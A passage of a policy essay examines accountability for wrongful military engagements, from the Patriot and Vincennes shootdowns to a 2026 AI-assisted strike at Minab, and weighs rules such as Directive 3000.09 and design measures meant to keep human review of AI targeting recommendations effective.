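Much of the disagreement comes from treating moral blame, criminal liability and public explanation as one question. Moral blame depends on whether people acted badly, given what they knew and could do. Criminal liability depends on whether a prosecutor can prove an offence, including the required state of mind. Public explanation depends on whether the victims' families and the public can find out what happened, who decided what, and why. A secret trial may therefore convict someone while explaining very little, and a good explanation may show that nobody was to blame.

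| Architecture | Moral blame | Criminal liability | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim assistance | Mainly the person who chose the target; the designers if the weapon switched targets | Closest to an ordinary shooting, because one person chose both the target and the attack | The shooter's account, and any video |
| Recommendation with approval | Shared by the approver, the people who maintained the data, and those who set the threshold and the pace | Difficult, because each person may have sincerely believed the label | The recommendation, the data behind it, and a record of who approved or overrode what |
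| Supervised engagement | Whoever set the criteria and the mode; the supervisor only if there was enough time and information to intervene | Depends mainly on what commanders knew when they allowed automatic fire | System logs, including the settings |
| Unsupervised engagement | Whoever launched the weapon, and whoever judged it fit for that area | Depends on what the person who launched it knew about the area and the weapon | Design and launch records, and any wreckage |

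Individual blame may be hardest to assign with recommendation systems, even though they keep a person in the loop. Dozens of people can contribute to one approval, each relying on the one before. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands", and the problem is much older than AI. By contrast, a Harpy crew chooses a place and a time, and nobody else makes a decision before the attack.

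Criminal liability can follow the same pattern. Someone who launches a weapon into a crowded city with no way to recall it may be easier to prosecute for an indiscriminate attack than someone who approves one wrong entry among 1,000. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, people programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, so they share the blame whatever its software did next. That may never be clear without records from Russia.

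### Consequences of the shootdowns

Hawley thought the reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director was unwarranted. In both shootdowns of 2003, he writes, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and the command climate reinforced that training. The case resembles Elish's crumple zone, since the board criticised training across the whole organisation but the recommended reprimand was for one officer. Automation made the director's mistake easier, but the Army could still have identified who set its policies on automatic mode and training if it had wanted to.

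The Navy's inquiry into Flight 655 found no negligent or culpable conduct by the crew of USS Vincennes. General Crist of Central Command proposed a letter of censure for the officer in charge of air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. The captain, Will Rogers, kept his command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for that service. The ship's automated Aegis recordings helped the investigators because they contradicted what the crew remembered, but senior officers decided that the errors were excusable in combat.

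A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had not fired at a real attacker and lost 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded him, and he left the service. The two cases differ in many ways, but a captain who compared them could reasonably conclude that firing was safer for his career. Discipline can therefore change the threshold for firing as much as any machine setting can.

Humans chose the target in the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, but only one person stood trial. In 1995 a court-martial acquitted James Wang, who had led the controllers on the radar plane, of dereliction of duty. The Air Force later barred the two F-15 pilots from flying for three years.

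Iran imposed by far the harshest penalties. In April 2023 a military court convicted ten people over Flight 752, sentencing the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and the others to between one and three. The judiciary didn't name the defendants, and an association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that protected senior officials. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice that July. The military court assigned criminal liability with little public explanation. By Iran's own account a person had decided to fire, so the obstacle was secrecy rather than doubt about whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

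The captain of USS Gettysburg, Justin Hodges, lost his command in January 2025, about a month after his ship shot down the Navy jet. He made the decision to fire, and investigators found that he had enough evidence to know better, so he is not simply a crumple zone. But Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy declined to say what other accountability actions it had taken and blacked out that part of the published investigation. So the public can't tell whether anyone answered for the identification and data-link faults that went unrepaired for weeks.

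Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group. Senior officers rarely make such admissions in these cases, and his came a year later. By then the airmen's accounts had leaked onto social media, and investigators reported that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability.

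### Minab

Many people may share the blame for the Minab strike, and the public has had little official explanation. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, the US military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so the claim needs caution, but it fits the reported early results of the damage assessment. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. In July, Mabourakh's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) accused the administration of stonewalling the public.

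In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding also concerns a country, while a conviction would require proof of what particular people knew. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court could not try anyone for the strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

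Earlier American mistakes led to very different consequences, although none is known to have involved AI. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the military disciplined nobody. Institutions evidently have wide discretion over who answers for a mistake, with or without automation.

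Bo warns that AI targeting systems are often difficult to audit, so investigators of the Minab strike might be unable to reconstruct why the software recommended a target. But the failures officials have described so far, such as the uncorrected database entry and the bypassed warnings, happened at points where people could have acted. Lawfare argues that investigators should also consider whether Hegseth's cuts to the offices that worked to reduce civilian harm contributed. The Pentagon could say who nominated the building, who bypassed the warnings and who approved the strike without explaining how Maven ranks its targets.

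## Rules and design measures meant to keep human judgement effective

To prevent wrongful engagements, governments set rules on how much a person must decide, and engineers build systems that help that person decide well. These safeguards take time or cost money, and some let attackers through.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement about when,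 where and why to use a weapon counts as human judgement over the use of force. An officer who sets a ship's gun to fire at fast incoming missiles can therefore meet the requirement without seeing any particular missile.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that this includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, and it remains so if the lock slips to a passing car, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Just Security's *The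 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, so a commander could change their category with an order.

The directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, as long as they select objects rather than people as targets. Phalanx and Patriot would normally qualify for the exemption. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon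 system", according to Breaking Defense.

One of the stricter technical requirements is that a weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A drone that strikes wherever it is when an enemy jams it would fail this requirement.

The directive also has a limited scope. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

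### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that the new version could put US troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

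Faster approval has a military benefit, because a ship is at risk while it waits for a better defence against drones. But Patriot's record suggests that testing was not the main obstacle. Tests had revealed its classification errors before 2003, and the Army fielded it without fully correcting them.

In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support this warning. Even if the law requires a person to authorise the use of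 force, that person may still approve almost everything the machine recommends.

The Pentagon also disagreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over who may limit the use of AI in weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon argued that the government should decide, within the law, how its forces use what they buy, and that a supplier able to influence its models while they were in use was a security risk. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal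 court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The UN talks and Britain's plans

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. There are three main positions:

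- Campaigners such as the Stop Killer Robots coalition, and a number of governments, want a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. They argue that no machine should make a decision to kill.
- Others favour two tiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and setting, and require supervision.
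- Russia and India have opposed a new binding treaty, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments. Governments in this group argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon.

The Red Cross's limits closely match the conditions in which automatic fire has worked best. A ban on every weapon that fires without approval would go further and leave a ship defenceless against a missile that arrives in 36 seconds. Relying on existing law avoids that problem, but the law does not specify how much time or information a supervisor needs. All three positions mainly concern weapons that select their own targets, so none would have stopped the Minab strike, where people approved the target.

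The talks run by consensus, so any government can block a text. This favours phrases that each government can interpret in its own way, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has been central to the US position, according to CNAS (2023). Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a resolution to continue work on the subject and three voted against. A treaty made that way might not include the countries that build most of these weapons.

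The best-known international text on automation bias is a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched outside the UN in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, undertaking to train personnel well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The West Point results suggest that training may help, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways.

Britain opposes weapons that operate without what it calls context-appropriate human involvement. At the same time, its 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Overton, who heads the London charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about human control in Britain's plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The failure to record harm may be the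 more serious concern, because a ministry that doesn't count civilian deaths can't tell whether a new system causes more of them.

### Setting authority by target, and adding places to intervene

Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode gave the software the same authority over easy and difficult targets. A safer design lets the software fire automatically at some classes of target but makes it wait for a person's decision on others. Later Army guidance follows this approach by requiring manual mode for aircraft and cruise missiles.

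Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would divide authority between humans and AI according to the environment. As a US Army platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his men to fire at what he took to be enemy fighters, and two American soldiers were wounded. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but argues that they can't replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. The distinction is reasonable, but he goes too far in calling it "straightforward" for sensors to tell objects apart in the sky. The Tornado, Flight 655 and the jets near USS Gettysburg were all in the air when crews or software misidentified them.

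Dividing authority by target class only works if the system classifies the target correctly, as Patriot failed to do with the Tornado. The division also lets some attackers through, because a cruise missile may hit before the crew approves a shot at it.

Intermediate intervention points are meant to give the crew influence between starting the system and taking over completely. For example, the crew could confirm the track's identity, let the machine choose an interceptor and time the launch, and keep the option to abort the interceptor in flight. In the F/A-18C shootdown, an operator could have aborted the missile but nobody did, which shows both the value and the limits of such points. No published trial seems to compare Patriot crews with and without them. Each point also adds delay. During three five-second pauses, a missile flying at 250 m/s comes 3.75 km closer.

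### Giving reviewers better evidence

Requiring a second source that does not draw on the first one's data can help catch errors when every reviewer relies on the same file. For Minab, imagery held by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency might have served as that second source. Defense One (2026) argues that Central Command failed to validate the Defense Intelligence Agency's data and that the pace of targeting overwhelmed the command's ability to check targets against the imagery.

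Agreement between sources can still mislead. Ramos had radio intercepts suggesting the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Men who expect an enemy in a particular direction are more likely to see one there, so the three reports may not have been independent.

Requiring two sources also means losing more valid targets. Suppose that each source confirms 90% of valid targets and wrongly confirms 10% of invalid ones, and that their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to confirm reduces the share of invalid targets that pass from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of valid targets lost from 10% to 19%.

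Warnings on old records are meant to catch data that was once right but may now be out of date. The Pentagon's software already had such warnings before Minab, but CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed them. A stronger version would block a target until someone had re-verified it, but if the software flags too many records, commanders have a reason to override it. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 planned targets, five of them wrong, and assumes that each check takes half an hour.

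| What triggers a check | Targets flagged | Wrong targets among them | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| No check in the past five years | 400 | 5 | 200 |
| Site looks different in newer images | 60 | 4 | 30 |

Comparing images finds four of the five errors with 6% of the work. It misses a building whose use changed but whose appearance did not. A force with little time could start with the 60 flagged sites and postpone strikes on the other sites with old records. Some real military targets would then survive the first days of a war.

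### Showing the machine's mode and faults

Operators may also be unaware of the machine's settings or faults, which a display can show. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18C shootdown, the tactical director did not know, or forgot, that his batteries were in automatic mode. The new watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know that identification friend or foe (IFF) had been failing. Directive 3000.09 requires an interface to give clear feedback on the system's status and to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take.

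In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. Sailors had moved steering control to another console without realising it and thought the ship had lost steering. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). The Navy's own review noted that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

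These cases show that confusion can cause accidents, but not how many a better display would prevent. A crew can read a status display in seconds, though it adds to an already crowded screen. False fault warnings are a more serious drawback, because a crew that wrongly believes its IFF equipment is broken will ignore a missile's failure to answer and may hold fire.

### Keeping reviewers alert

A reviewer who must record a judgement before seeing the machine's advice can't simply copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think about an AI's suggestions by having them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but participants liked them least. People in the aircraft-identification surveys also answered before seeing the advice,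 and some still switched to it when it was wrong.

This measure takes extra time because the reviewer has to study a case that the machine has already analysed. That is feasible for a strike planned a day ahead, but not when a supervisor has 11 seconds. An armed force could hide the machine's advice in one case out of ten, which would add less work and show how well its analysts do without it.

Limiting reviewers' workload is meant to keep them from rushing. According to GZERO Media (2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's reporting, language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, while people became less able to cross-check them. With twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, each of 5,000 daily targets could get less than six person-minutes of review.

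If commanders instead required a full person-hour of review per target, the same 20 reviewers could clear 480 targets a day. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, or about 430 a day, so the average day would have fallen within this limit. On the first day, however, commanders would have had to postpone more than half of the 1,000 strikes, and some of the surviving launchers might have fired at American forces or Israeli cities.

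How much that delay matters depends partly on whether faster strikes win wars. Steven Feldstein, the former official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Commanders could also exempt urgent targets such as missile launchers and apply the limit to buildings, which don't move.

Planting errors for operators to catch is meant to keep them vigilant when real errors are rare. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

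Planting wrong recommendations among the real ones makes errors less rare for the people reviewing an AI's targeting recommendations. If five of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer sees one error in every 200. Adding 50 planted errors raises this to about one in 19, with only 5% more work. It also lets armed forces measure how many errors each reviewer catches, which they rarely know. But reviewers who expect more errors will probably reject more valid targets too. If the share they reject rises from 5% to 7%, they will reject about 20 more of the 995 valid targets. The software must also make it impossible for anyone to fire at a planted target.

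### Feedback from operators during development

Operators often find faults that designers did not foresee, but in many military projects operators see the system only near the end. Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence. By the time operators report a problem, fixing it may be too expensive. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made during early concept development.

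In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. A rounding error in the battery's clock grew as its computer ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres, so the software looked for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists had already written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Asking the crews might have corrected that assumption.

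Ding contrasts such failures with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that worked closely with users and whose programs supported the 2021 evacuation from Kabul. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three accidents and one success, which was an airlift and not a targeting operation. Early feedback takes money and soldiers' time, and each change needs new tests, which can delay a weapon that troops need. But it can reduce both wrongful engagements and missed valid targets, whereas requiring a second source or setting a stricter limit usually prevents wrongful engagements but causes more valid targets to be missed.

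### Using AI to check AI after Minab

After the Minab strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and Central Command has strengthened the procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. Pentagon officials said Maven still does not select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct the official intelligence databases, so an error that one analyst clears up in Maven may still be there for the next user.

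The argument for such checks is that software can search the web and compare years of satellite images for thousands of targets, which people cannot do. Ramos, who opposes letting machines decide to kill, thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake.

One objection is that the checker may share the recommender's data and would then repeat the same errors across the whole target list. Albergotti thinks AI might have caught the Minab error but warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". Reviewers may also commit an error of omission by treating the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid.

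Suppose that reviewers working alone catch half of the wrong targets, but once an AI has checked the list, they trust it and catch only 10% of those it missed. If the AI catches 80%, only 18% of the wrong targets get through, compared with 50% before. If it relies on the same flawed data as the list and catches only 30%, 63% get through. With these figures, the AI has to catch at least 45% of the wrong targets to improve on reviewers working alone. The check also loses valid targets when a false flag delays a strike.

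Central Command has not published how often its human reviewers catch errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm increased. The United States loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, which could explain some of the increase. The software has also changed greatly since then. Even so, claims that AI protects civilians need better evidence than its makers' expectations.

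The benefit also depends on whether armed forces add AI to human review or replace people with it. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. One person can't examine many flags a day, and has even less time to look for errors the software didn't flag.

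Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no rule requires a pause and an independent audit after a strike does grave civilian harm. Pausing every strike would give the enemy time to recover, but a narrower rule could suspend only strikes that rely on the same kind of evidence as the harmful one, such as old database entries for buildings, until auditors found out how the error passed every check.
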